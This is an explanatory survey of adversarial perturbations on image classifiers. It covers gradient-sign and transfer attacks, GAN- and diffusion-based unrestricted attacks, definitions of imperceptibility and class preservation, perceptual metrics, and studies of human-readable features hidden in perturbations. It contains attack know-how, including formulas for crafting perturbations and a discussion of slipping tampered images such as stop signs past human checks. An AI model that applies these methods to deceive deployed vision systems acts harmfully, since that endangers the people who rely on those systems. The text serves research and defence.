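# Semantic coherence and human interpretability of adversarial image perturbations

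## Adversarial images and the generative models used to make them

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that makes an image classifier mislabel it. The classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes pixel values and returns a label such as "ostrich" or "stop sign". If x is the original image and x′ is the attacked one, the perturbation is δ = x′ − x. An adversarial example is an altered or generated image that the model misclassifies but people still classify correctly.

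The earliest perturbations looked like faint static. Since about 2017, researchers have also made adversarial examples with generative models, which are networks that produce new images after training on real ones. The resulting changes can often be named, such as a thicker pen stroke, a different texture or a narrower tower. Experiments can test whether people notice or understand these changes, and whether that is related to the strength of the attack.

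### The discovery

In the early 2000s, spammers evaded text filters by adding innocent words to their messages. Images needed surprisingly little alteration. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a change too small to see could change the label a network gave an image, and they coined the term "adversarial examples". For each image x, they picked a wrong label l and looked for the smallest change r that made the network output l. Because an exact search is hard, they minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l), which balances the size of the change against the network's loss for the wrong label.

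They succeeded on every image they tried. AlexNet, a widely used photo classifier, labeled every attacked picture they printed "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness levels of an ordinary digital image. They magnified the differences tenfold to make them visible on the page.

Random noise fools a classifier far less effectively than adversarial changes do, so the direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

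### One step of a pixel attack

An attacker finds a good direction using the same loss function L that was used to train the classifier. The network turns an image into a probability for each class, and L measures how badly those probabilities fit the true label y. L is usually −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network gives the true class. This loss is about 0.1 when p(y) is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. After training has adjusted the network's weights to lower the loss, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

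The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, written ∇L, is a list with one number per pixel value. Each number is a slope: how fast the loss rises if that value goes up a little and all others stay put. One backward pass through the network computes the whole list. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into an attack that takes a single step:

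x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

The sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative, so every pixel value moves by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Take ε = 8/255, or eight brightness levels, and four pixel values with invented slopes (per unit on the 0-to-1 scale):

| Pixel value | Slope of the loss | Direction | Value after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +0.40 | up | 128 |
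| 200 | −0.02 | down | 192 |
| 37 | +0.10 | up | 45 |
| 252 | +0.30 | up | 255 |

The last value would reach 260, above the 8-bit maximum of 255, so attack code clips it to the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. The second pixel changes by the full eight levels even though its slope is tiny.

Multiplying each change by its slope and adding the results predicts a negligible rise in the loss, about 0.02. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average slope is only 0.001 in size, the same step raises the loss by roughly 150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7, enough to cut the probability of the true class from 90% to below 1%. This estimate assumes the loss rises in a straight line, though real networks are nonlinear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the combined effect to grow with the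 number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel's change stays fixed. Random noise lacks this effect because its changes are unrelated to the slopes, so their contributions mostly cancel.

A single gradient step with ε = 0.25 gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9% on handwritten digits. That change is a quarter of the full pixel range and is plainly visible, but an ε of only 0.007 was enough to cause a photograph of a panda to be misclassified. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a common refinement that takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one and clips the total change to ε. It finds better perturbations than the single step.

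The perturbation looks like static because nothing in the formula favours changes that resemble anything recognisable. Neighbouring pixels may move in opposite directions, so a smooth patch of sky can come out speckled.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

The step above is untargeted because any wrong label will do. A targeted attack aims at a particular wrong label t. It computes the loss for t instead of y and moves the pixels to lower it, which gives x′ = x − ε·sign(∇L(x, t)); *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) presents both formulas together. The "ostrich" pictures came from a targeted attack. The distinction matters for readability because a targeted attack specifies a class whose features people can look for in the result.

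Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, and justifies studying white-box attacks as a way to test systems against the worst case.

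Computing the gradient step requires the model's weights. An attacker without them can compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a different model to which the attacker has full access, and hope that it also works on the target. A perturbation that works on another model is said to transfer. Szegedy and colleagues saw transfer from the start, but its success varied between models. Adversarial digits computed on one small network caused a 20% error rate on a similar network and under 3% on a classifier of another design.

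Transfer can be much stronger. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built universal perturbations, single fixed patterns that cause errors on most images to which an attacker adds them. With a budget of 10 brightness levels, a pattern computed on the network VGG-19 changed the label of 78% of test photographs on VGG-19 itself and of 54% to 74% on five other networks. (Their figure counts every label that changes. The attack success rate, the more usual measure, is the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong, counted over images it first got right.)

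These attacks are all norm-bounded, meaning that they must keep their pixel changes within a fixed numerical limit ε. The limit may apply to the largest change to any single value, as in the worked example, or to the overall length of the perturbation as a vector. An unrestricted attack has no such limit, but the image must keep its meaning and look unmodified. For example, turning a red car blue changes thousands of pixels by large amounts and exceeds any sensible ε, but the result is still an ordinary picture of a car. To make such changes reliably, an attacker needs some model of what ordinary pictures look like.

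### GANs, autoencoders and diffusion models

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN. ("Adversarial" refers here to the training method and has nothing to do with adversarial examples.) A GAN consists of two networks. The generator G takes a list of random numbers z, the latent code, and outputs an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real training data. Training alternates between them. One update changes D to raise

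log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z))),

where x is a real image, and the next changes G to lower the second term. The paper compares the pair to counterfeiters and police. In theory the process ends when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and D can do no better than answer ½ every time. In practice a generator may collapse and give nearly the same picture for many codes.

After training, the generator alone is enough to make images, and nearby codes tend to produce similar images. It does not map photographs back to codes, so an attacker who wants to alter a particular photo must add a method for finding its code.

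An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a code, z = f(x), and a decoder, which reconstructs the image from the code, x̂ = g(z). Training minimises the difference between x and x̂. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, notes that a randomly chosen code often decodes to something meaningless in a plain autoencoder, because training does not control what the decoder produces from codes that lie between those of real images. Variational autoencoders fill most of these gaps by adding a penalty that pulls the codes towards a smooth bell-curve distribution. Their images tend to be blurry because a squared-error loss favours averages. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, countered the blur by adding a discriminator that evaluates small patches and a loss based on perceptual similarity.

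Diffusion models go back to Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, whose idea was to destroy the structure in data slowly and train a model to restore it. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, made the idea produce high-quality images. The noising half involves no learning. After t steps an image x₀ has become

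xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · n,

where n is random noise and aₜ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over 1,000 steps. The network receives xₜ and t, and training teaches it to predict n. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise, adds back a little fresh noise, and repeats this until it reaches step zero. Large-scale layout takes shape in the early steps and fine detail in the late ones.

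Rombach and colleagues ran this process on the codes of an autoencoder instead of on pixels, which required far less computation. They also gave the denoising network a second input, such as a class label or a text prompt, so that each step moves the result toward "church" or "dog". An attacker can add a small adjustment from the attacked classifier at each step, a technique called guidance.

### Why a decoded image tends to look like a photograph

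Generators and decoders produce realistic images partly because training penalises them for output that differs from real images. The other reason is the geometry of the space of possible images. Most possible settings of a pixel grid look like static. According to the manifold hypothesis, real images occupy a thin, low-dimensional surface within that space, so a short code can hold everything that varies between them. *High Fidelity Image Synthesis With Deep VAEs In Latent Space* (2023) gives this hypothesis as the motivation for compressing images.

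Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, used codes of 128 numbers for colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, which have 12,288 values. A pixel attack can change each of these values independently, while an attack on the code can change only the 128 numbers, each of which affects many pixels together. A small change Δz in the code changes the image by approximately J·Δz, where the columns of the matrix J are 128 fixed patterns, one for each number in the code. Every small perturbation is therefore a mixture of these patterns, which reflect how the generator has learned that pictures vary, so it looks like a change in lighting or shape far more often than like speckle.

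The tendency has limits. Codes far from those that occurred in training can decode to meaningless images. Mild compression also leaves more room for fine patterns. If the autoencoder shrinks each side of a 512-by-512-pixel photograph by a factor of eight, the code still has 4,096 positions, each with several numbers. A picture can also look entirely photographic but show something different from the original.

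### From static to nameable changes

Zhao and colleagues used the geometry in 2017 by searching among codes close to that of a given image until the classifier's label changed. For one handwritten digit, slightly thickening the bottom stroke and thinning the one above it was enough to make the classifier label it "2". For a classifier that distinguished churches from towers, the successful changes sharpened a roof, narrowed a building or turned a tree into a tower. That classifier was weak, with an accuracy of 71.3% on ordinary images, and a person might well agree with its label for a church with a new tower beside it.

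A year later Song, Kushman and Shu (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped the original image. They chose a class, searched the codes of a class-conditional GAN for images that the target classifier got wrong, and had people confirm that the images showed the intended class. The images got past defences with a mathematical guarantee against norm-bounded attacks, because such a guarantee covers only small changes to a given image and these images did not start from one. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) also searches a GAN's codes, using a method modelled on natural selection.

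The security threat from an adversarial image depends on how the image looks to people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives the example of a stop sign that a car reads as a 45 mph limit. People may report the sign or take it down if they can see that someone has tampered with it, but human checks won't help if they can't. A small ε is a rough proxy for invisibility. Unrestricted attacks have no such proxy, so only tests with people can show whether they go unnoticed.

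Interpretability also matters because a perturbation can reveal something about the model. Zhao and colleagues complained that noise-like perturbations expose an error without showing why the decision changed or what would prevent the error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had already encountered this problem in a linear classifier, about the simplest kind there is, trained to separate 3s from 7s. The most damaging perturbation for that classifier is known exactly, and it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, but people looking at it cannot readily see that it has anything to do with 3s and 7s.

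A generator that can only draw digits will return a digit-like change, such as a thickened stroke, whatever the classifier relies on, so the change may reveal less about the classifier than it seems to. Goodfellow and colleagues raised this objection in the 2014 paper that introduced the gradient-sign step, about geometric images that other researchers had evolved to fool classifiers. They attributed the geometry to the search procedure, since noise with one gradient step added could fool a network just as well.

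## Coherent, readable, class-preserving and unnoticeable are four different properties

Researchers use words such as "semantic", "natural" and "interpretable" for four different properties, each of which needs its own test: whether a change fits the picture, whether people can tell what it added or removed, whether they still give the image its original label, and whether they notice that someone has altered it.

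An image perturbation is semantically coherent if it corresponds to something people can name in the scene, such as a colour, texture, part or object, and fits the rest of the image. A researcher can test for this by showing people the original and attacked images side by side and asking what is different. If the change is coherent, their answers should agree and they should find the attacked image plausible.

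Readability is how well people can tell, from the perturbation or the attacked image, which class or feature the attack removed or added. The natural test is a multiple-choice question. With twenty class names to choose from, random guesses are right 5% of the time, so accuracy well above 5% is evidence that the content is readable.

An attack preserves the class if people give the attacked image the same label as the original or, for an image generated from scratch, the label the attacker intended. The test is to have people label attacked images without seeing the originals. People should label the originals too, because they also make mistakes on ordinary photographs.

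Imperceptibility means that people rate attacked images as no more modified than real ones, within a stated margin. To test it, researchers mix attacked and real images, ask people to rate each one on its own, and compare the average ratings.

The properties an attacker needs depend on the situation. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes someone who wants to get an illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter. This attack must preserve the content but can be obvious, because the viewers want it to succeed and won't mind cropping or a wide border as long as they can still enjoy the fight.

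Gilmer and colleagues distinguished five levels of constraint. People cannot detect an indistinguishable perturbation even when they compare the image with the original. A content-preserving perturbation may be obvious, as long as the content stays the same. A non-suspicious input only has to look real, a content-constrained input only has to show certain content, such as a cat, and an unconstrained input can be anything. A red car turned blue is non-suspicious but not indistinguishable, because the blue car looks real on its own even though the change is obvious next to the original.

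*A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023) attributes only three levels to the same paper: imperceptible, content-preserving and unconstrained. Under these levels, the blue car and a car with garish, obviously fake paint would both count as content-preserving.

### A formal definition

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, complained that the literature discusses unrestricted adversarial examples imprecisely, and proposed three testable conditions. (SCOOTER is their framework for testing such attacks with human raters.)

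The definition starts from an image x that comes from a source distribution X, the population of ordinary images the attacker works with. The image has exactly one correct label c, and the attacked model f gets it right, so f(x) = c. The attacker applies a transformation T, which no limit on pixel changes defines, and obtains x′ = T(x). P_H(y | x) is the share of human annotators who give image x the label y, and "arg max" picks the label with the largest share. R_H(x) is a person's rating of how modified x looks, and E[·] is an average. The attacked image x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets all three conditions:

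1. Semantic preservation: arg max P_H(y | x) = arg max P_H(y | x′). The most common human label stays the same.
2. Attack success: f(x′) ≠ arg max P_H(y | x′). The model disagrees with that label.
3. Δ-imperceptibility: |E[R_H(x′)] − E[R_H(x)]| ≤ Δ, for x from X. Attacked and original images get nearly the same average rating, where Δ is the largest gap that still counts as negligible.

Under the assumptions about c, an attack doesn't count as a success if the model already got the image wrong, or if the image shows two objects and the attack only switches the model from one valid label to the other.

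Fazlija and colleagues use a rating scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real") and set Δ at 0.2. If real photographs average 0.9, the attacked images must average between 0.7 and 1.1. They use an equivalence test because a small study can fail to find a significant difference even when the gap is large. The test must reject two hypotheses: that the attacked images score more than 0.2 below the real ones, and that they score more than 0.2 above.

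The standard for comparison is X, the source, rather than an ideal of photorealism. ImageNet, the large photo collection in most of these experiments, contains old, low-resolution pictures with odd lighting that a modern viewer may find strange, so an attacked image with the same quirks can pass. The same definition works for attacks on cartoons or computer-generated scenes.

The conditions are looser than they look. Condition 1 depends only on the most common label, so an image that 95% of people called a hen still passes if the attack cuts that share to 55%. Condition 3 compares averages, so it describes an attack better than it describes any single image. An attack can meet it despite a few blatant failures if many of its other images are good.

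The definition also leaves out images that a generator makes from scratch, since conditions 1 and 3 require an original image. Song and colleagues, who generated such images, counted any realistic image as adversarial if the model's label differs from the one people would give. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) relaxed "realistic" to "recognisable", so that a crude picture counts as long as people can tell what it shows. That version still requires class preservation but not imperceptibility. None of these definitions requires coherence or readability, so an attack could satisfy all of them with a change that nobody can name.

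### A repainted wall and a hen with a comb

Suppose a photograph shows a lizard in front of a cream wall, and an attacker turns the wall green until the classifier outputs "teapot". As Fazlija and colleagues point out, a wall looks natural in many colours, while a person or the sky does not. The change is coherent, people still see a lizard, and if the new colour is clean they have no reason to suspect tampering. But even someone who compared both pictures and could name the feature that changed could not guess from the green wall that the attack added "teapot".

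A hen gives the opposite result. ImageNet has separate classes for hens and roosters, and an attacker who wants the rooster label could enlarge and redden the bird's comb. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* shows a mild version of this: a targeted attack averaged over 270 networks gave a hen a larger, redder comb and brighter feathers. As the comb grows, the change becomes easier to read, and at some point most people call the bird a rooster. The classifier's label then matches theirs, so the image fails both conditions 1 and 2 and is no longer an attack.

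A perturbation that fails as an attack, such as one that adds a comb to a bird, might still be a good explanation of the classifier's decision. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) defines a counterfactual explanation as the smallest semantically meaningful change to an input that achieves a desired output. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that such explanations are formally equivalent to adversarial examples but differ in what the change means to people. The comb makes "rooster" a reasonable answer, which both spoils the attack and makes the change informative about the classifier.

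Class preservation can fail in this way even within a strict pixel budget. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked a network they had trained to resist attacks. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 in images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. The network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled those 2,629 images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the human labellers chose the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had in effect drawn an object of another class.

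With only three raters, all from the research team, the exact rate is uncertain, and CIFAR-10 images are hard to recognize even without an attack. But poor image quality does not explain the result, because the same raters were about 25% more accurate on the unattacked versions, though seeing those second may have helped them a little. The finding also fits *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), which reports that perturbations against robustly trained networks tend to show features of another class, and that the resulting images can often pass for members of that class.

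### A dimmed photograph and a shifted one

Two harmless edits show what can go wrong when people judge the perturbation alone.

Dimming a photograph by 10% changes a pixel value of 200 to 180 and 50 to 45, so the perturbation is δ = 0.9x − x = −0.1x. Multiplying δ by −10 recovers the photograph exactly. People usually can't see anything in a difference image without some such rescaling, and anyone who can label the photograph can label the rescaled δ. It would therefore get a near-perfect score on a readability test. Yet the dimming changes nothing in the scene and need not change the classifier's label. A pixel budget doesn't rule out such perturbations, because dimming by 3% changes no value by more than 7.65 levels, which is within the common limit of eight.

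This complicates any finding that people can recognise the original object in a perturbation. For instance, the masking effect in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* is also an inverted copy of features in the image, although those perturbations do fool classifiers.

Now shift a photograph one pixel to the right. Each pixel takes the value of its left-hand neighbour, so δ is the difference between neighbours. Take one row that crosses a bright object on a dark background:

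| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Shifted | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| δ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −150 | 0 | 0 | +150 | 0 |

The perturbation is large at the object's left and right edges and zero wherever the picture is flat. Together, these edge pixels trace the object's outline, with gaps where the outline runs horizontally. The change of 150 levels is almost nineteen times the eight-level limit.

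People hardly notice a one-pixel shift. In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) showed 30 participants pairs of images side by side and asked whether the two were the same. For a one-pixel shift, 80.7% of the responses were "same", compared with 93.3% for identical pairs. For a two-pixel shift, the figure fell to 56%. The participants knew that some images might be shifted, which probably made them more alert than usual.

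*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point about slight rotations and adds that, conversely, removing a few important edges can change what people see while the pixel distance stays small.

### Judging the perturbation or the attacked image

Class preservation and imperceptibility depend on the attacked image x′, because that is the picture people see. Coherence depends on both x and x′, because it concerns how the scene changes between them. Only readability can be judged from the perturbation δ alone, and even then a high score may mean very little, as the dimmed photograph shows.

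The problem is worst for attacks that regenerate the whole image. If z is the latent code of x, Δz the attack's change to it and g the decoder, the perturbation has two parts:

δ = [g(z + Δz) − g(z)] + [g(z) − x]

The first bracket is the effect of the attack. The second is the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which is present even without an attack. A decoder that blurs slightly loses the most detail at edges, and one that moves a contour by a pixel adds the pattern in the table above. Either way, δ contains a recognisable outline of the object, which a viewer could easily mistake for the content of the attack. Researchers can remove the reconstruction error by subtracting g(z), the output of the same process without the attack, instead of the original photograph.

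That correction is less useful when the attack redraws the scene. Fazlija and colleagues describe the output of one diffusion attack, ACA, as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. Subtracting the original from such an image gives something like a double exposure, with the new scene in positive and the old one in negative. People may well recognise objects in it, but this is weak evidence of what fooled the classifier.

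A study that shows people δ therefore needs control images, made by subtracting the original image from a harmless edit of similar size, such as dimming, blurring or plain reconstruction. If people label the control images equally well, the score reflects the subtraction rather than the attack.

### Automatic metrics

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so many papers report a computed score instead. The oldest score used as a stand-in for imperceptibility is the pixel norm. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with over 100 citations, used pixel norms in their attacks. Half of the 27 used them because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception. The rest gave no justification.

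SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images patch by patch and averages the results. For patches with means μ and μ′, variances s² and s′² and covariance s_xx′, it is

SSIM = [2μμ′ / (μ² + μ′²)] · [2s_xx′ / (s² + s′²)],

apart from small constants that prevent division by zero. The first factor measures agreement in brightness and the second agreement in contrast and pattern. Identical images score 1. The photograph dimmed by 10% scores (1.8/1.81)² ≈ 0.99, so SSIM handles that case sensibly.

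LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares the internal activations that two images produce in a neural network. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains that LPIPS normalises the activations at each position, then applies weights learned from human judgements of similarity. Lower values mean the images are more alike.

LPIPS and SSIM can both give wrong results on shifted images. Ghildyal and Liu used each metric to rank pairs of distorted images by closeness to a reference, then shifted the distorted images by one pixel. On 64×64-pixel images, the shift reversed SSIM's ranking in 13.1% of cases and LPIPS's in 6.8%. Deliberate attacks on LPIPS cause worse errors. *E-LPIPS* (2019) constructed pairs that people find different although their LPIPS distance is small, and pairs with a large LPIPS distance after a visually small change.

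SSIM and LPIPS measure how far an image is from the original, whereas condition 3 of the SCOOTER definition concerns whether the image stands out among real ones. If an attack convincingly turns a red car blue, the image is far from the original but may still look unmodified. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) nonetheless treats low LPIPS as evidence of "stealthiness". When Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 such metrics with human ratings, none tracked the ratings reliably across attacks.

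The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares whole sets of images, so it can't score a single picture. It summarises the network features of each set by their mean and covariance, then measures the distance between the two summaries. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) uses it in the standard way, with lower values meaning that generated images are closer to real ones. FID also ignores which altered image came from which original. If an attack only shuffled the images within a set, FID would be zero even though every label might be wrong. In the SCOOTER study, the attack that people found easiest to spot got the best score on a close relative of FID.

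Researchers can use CLIP similarity as a proxy for coherence or class preservation, for example by comparing an attacked photo with the words "a photo of a hen". CLIP is a pair of networks that turn images and texts into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the text's. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) warns that the scores are not calibrated across texts and can miss composition errors, such as the right objects in the wrong arrangement. CLIP can also be attacked. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) found that images built to lower the CLIP score always did so, but some matched the text better than the originals on richer measures of similarity.

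Robustly trained classifiers are another possible stand-in for human labellers because they resist small perturbations as people do, but they only partly match people's choices. Reznik (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared four of them with 60 people who chose between two categories for each image. The classifiers predicted people's choices better than chance but worse than the majority view of other participants did, and 17 further models showed the same pattern. The gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs, because the test images were built to make models disagree, but a stand-in would have to work on attacked images.

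Some papers use the location of a perturbation as a substitute for its readability. In *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021) built an attack with an SSIM limit and compared its changes with class activation maps, which mark the regions that contribute most to a classifier's decision. The changes overlapped with these regions at two to three times the precision of norm-bounded attacks, and the researchers called the perturbations "semantically explainable". But static confined to a dog's face would also overlap well with such a map, and people could neither name the change nor read a class from it.

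Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, use "interpretable" in a different sense, to mean that a person can describe the feature. They prefer features that do not resemble the target class, such as coloured circles that make a classifier label a bee as a fly. A person can describe the circles, but nothing about them suggests a fly. They used another classifier's confidence to estimate how realistic a person would find such a feature.

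| Property | Question for people | Automatic proxy | What the proxy misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic coherence | What changed between these two pictures, and does it fit the scene? | CLIP similarity to a description of the scene | Wrong arrangements of the right objects; scores from different descriptions are not comparable |
| Readability | Which of these classes or features did the attack add or remove? | Overlap with a class activation map | What the change depicts, as opposed to where it is |
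| Class preservation | What does this picture show? | CLIP similarity to the class name; a robust classifier's label | Cases where the model and people disagree, which attacks seek out |
| Imperceptibility | How sure are you that this picture is real or modified? | SSIM and LPIPS against the original; FID between sets | SSIM and LPIPS: large edits that look natural. FID: flaws in single images |

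## Readable features hidden in ordinary pixel attacks

Pixel attacks are the baseline for judging attacks built on generative models. The changes a generator makes that people can name are something new if the noise added by pixel attacks contains nothing recognisable. If that noise already contains faint recognisable shapes, the generator may only make them easier to see. Researchers disagree about whether the noise contains such shapes, largely because they disagree about what classifiers learn.

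### Patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that classifiers learn patterns that people can't see but that do predict the label. Training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier can use a faint pixel statistic that correlates with "dog" as readily as it uses a tail or ears. On this view, attacks work by altering such patterns.

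Their definitions use two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry it looks, and is scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1.

- A feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, meaning that it correlates with the label.
- It is robustly useful if E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where the minimum is over all perturbations δ within the attacker's budget. The correlation survives the worst perturbation.
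- It is useful but non-robust if it correlates with the label and the correlation does not survive.

Suppose furriness has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, and an attacker can lower that correlation by at most 0.1. Furriness is then a robust feature, because its correlation stays at 0.7 or higher. If a faint texture has a correlation of 0.5 and the attacker can lower it by 1.0, the correlation can fall to −0.5, and the texture then indicates the wrong class.

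Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each photo, they picked a random target class, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier output that class, and changed the label to match. A photo of a dog might now be labelled "ship". Because the targets were random, the visible content was almost useless for predicting the new labels, which left only the perturbations to learn from. A new classifier trained on this set did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photos.

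*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with ten broad classes of ImageNet photos. The new classifier reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.7% for a classifier trained on the true labels.

This view also explains why attacks transfer between models, since separately trained networks are likely to learn many of the same non-robust features. It led Ilyas and colleagues to argue that interpretability methods hide some of the features a model uses when they force its explanations to look meaningful.

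Non-robust features may not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged earlier work that constructed adversarial examples from which a new model learns nothing that generalizes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of network weights.

Papers also disagree about how unreadable non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes robust features as rich in edges and meaningful colour combinations, and non-robust ones as noise without meaning to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless in isolation but are entangled with visible parts of the object. If so, a perturbation could consist of fragments of something readable.

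### The argument that human features are there but hidden

Menn, Feng and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, argued that static-like perturbations contain features people can recognise. They reasoned that people label training photos by features they can see, so a classifier that reproduces those labels must rely on such features at least in part. An attack has to alter what the classifier relies on, so perturbations should contain traces of those features.

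The argument makes this likely but does not prove it. An attack might fool a classifier that relies on both visible and invisible features by changing only the invisible ones. The mislabelled training set shows how much information invisible features can carry.

Menn and colleagues proposed two reasons why any human-readable features in a perturbation would be hidden. First, each network has learned only some of the useful features, so its perturbation contains only fragments of the object. Second, the gradient is noisy. They illustrated this with a linear classifier and two pixels that always have the same value. The classifier's output depends only on the sum of the two weights, so weights of 10 and −8 work as well as 1 and 1. But with weights of 10 and −8, an attack pushes the two pixels in opposite directions, which produces speckle. They suggested that training on attacked images makes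 gradients more readable because it favours small, evenly spread weights.

Different networks should have different noise and different gaps, so Menn and colleagues averaged perturbations of the same photo over many networks:

V(x) = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢ(x + Nᵢⱼ)

Here Vᵢ is the perturbation computed on network i, m = 270 is the number of networks, n = 10 is the number of slightly different copies of the photo, and Nᵢⱼ is the faint random noise that makes the copies differ. Each final perturbation is the average of 2,700 perturbations. The copies only provide more perturbations to average, and recognisable shapes emerge without them, though less clearly.

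The main experiment used 200 ImageNet photos from 20 classes and three gradient-based attacks: BIM (which repeats small gradient-sign steps), CW and DeepFool. Menn and colleagues also tried the Square attack on 40 photos and the One-pixel attack on ten, both of which search by trial and error without gradients. The One-pixel attack, set here to change three pixels at a time, needed about 80 hours of computing per photo.

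For a photo of a shark, the perturbation from a single network looked like noise, but the average across networks showed the shark's outline. The shape was a negative of the original, so adding it to the photo lowered the shark's contrast. Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect. It appeared with all five attacks when they were untargeted. In one example, a network recognised a tree frog with 87.5% confidence, but after masking it output "African chameleon" with 81.0%.

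Targeted attacks mostly produced a generation effect, adding features of the target class. When the target for a Siamese cat was "tiger", its fur and blue eyes turned orange and its stripes grew stronger. The effect appeared only between similar classes. There are many ways to make a network classify a car as a snake, so perturbations from different networks tend to cancel when averaged.

### How readable and how strong the averages were

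Menn and colleagues inverted the averaged BIM perturbations so people saw a positive image, and rescaled their brightness and contrast to match ordinary photos. Forty-eight people, in four groups of twelve, then labelled the images by choosing from the 20 class names. After the researchers dropped the highest and lowest score in each group, the average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing.

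The human test did not include single-network perturbations. Instead, the network VGG-16 was tested on both kinds. It correctly labeled 4.5% to 5.5% of the single-network perturbations, which is chance level, and 38% to 56% of the averaged ones.

To compare the strength of the attacks, they kept only the sign of each value and set its size to 0.02, about five brightness levels. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the original photos correctly. Perturbations from one network, ResNet-50, lowered accuracy to 63.3%, and averaged ones lowered it to 13.2%. These last two figures leave out ResNet-50 itself, where the comparison goes the other way:

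| Change to the photo (BIM attack) | Accuracy of the other three networks | Accuracy of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 83.0% |
| Random noise of the same size | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Perturbation from ResNet-50 alone | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Average over 270 networks | 13.2% | 13.0% |

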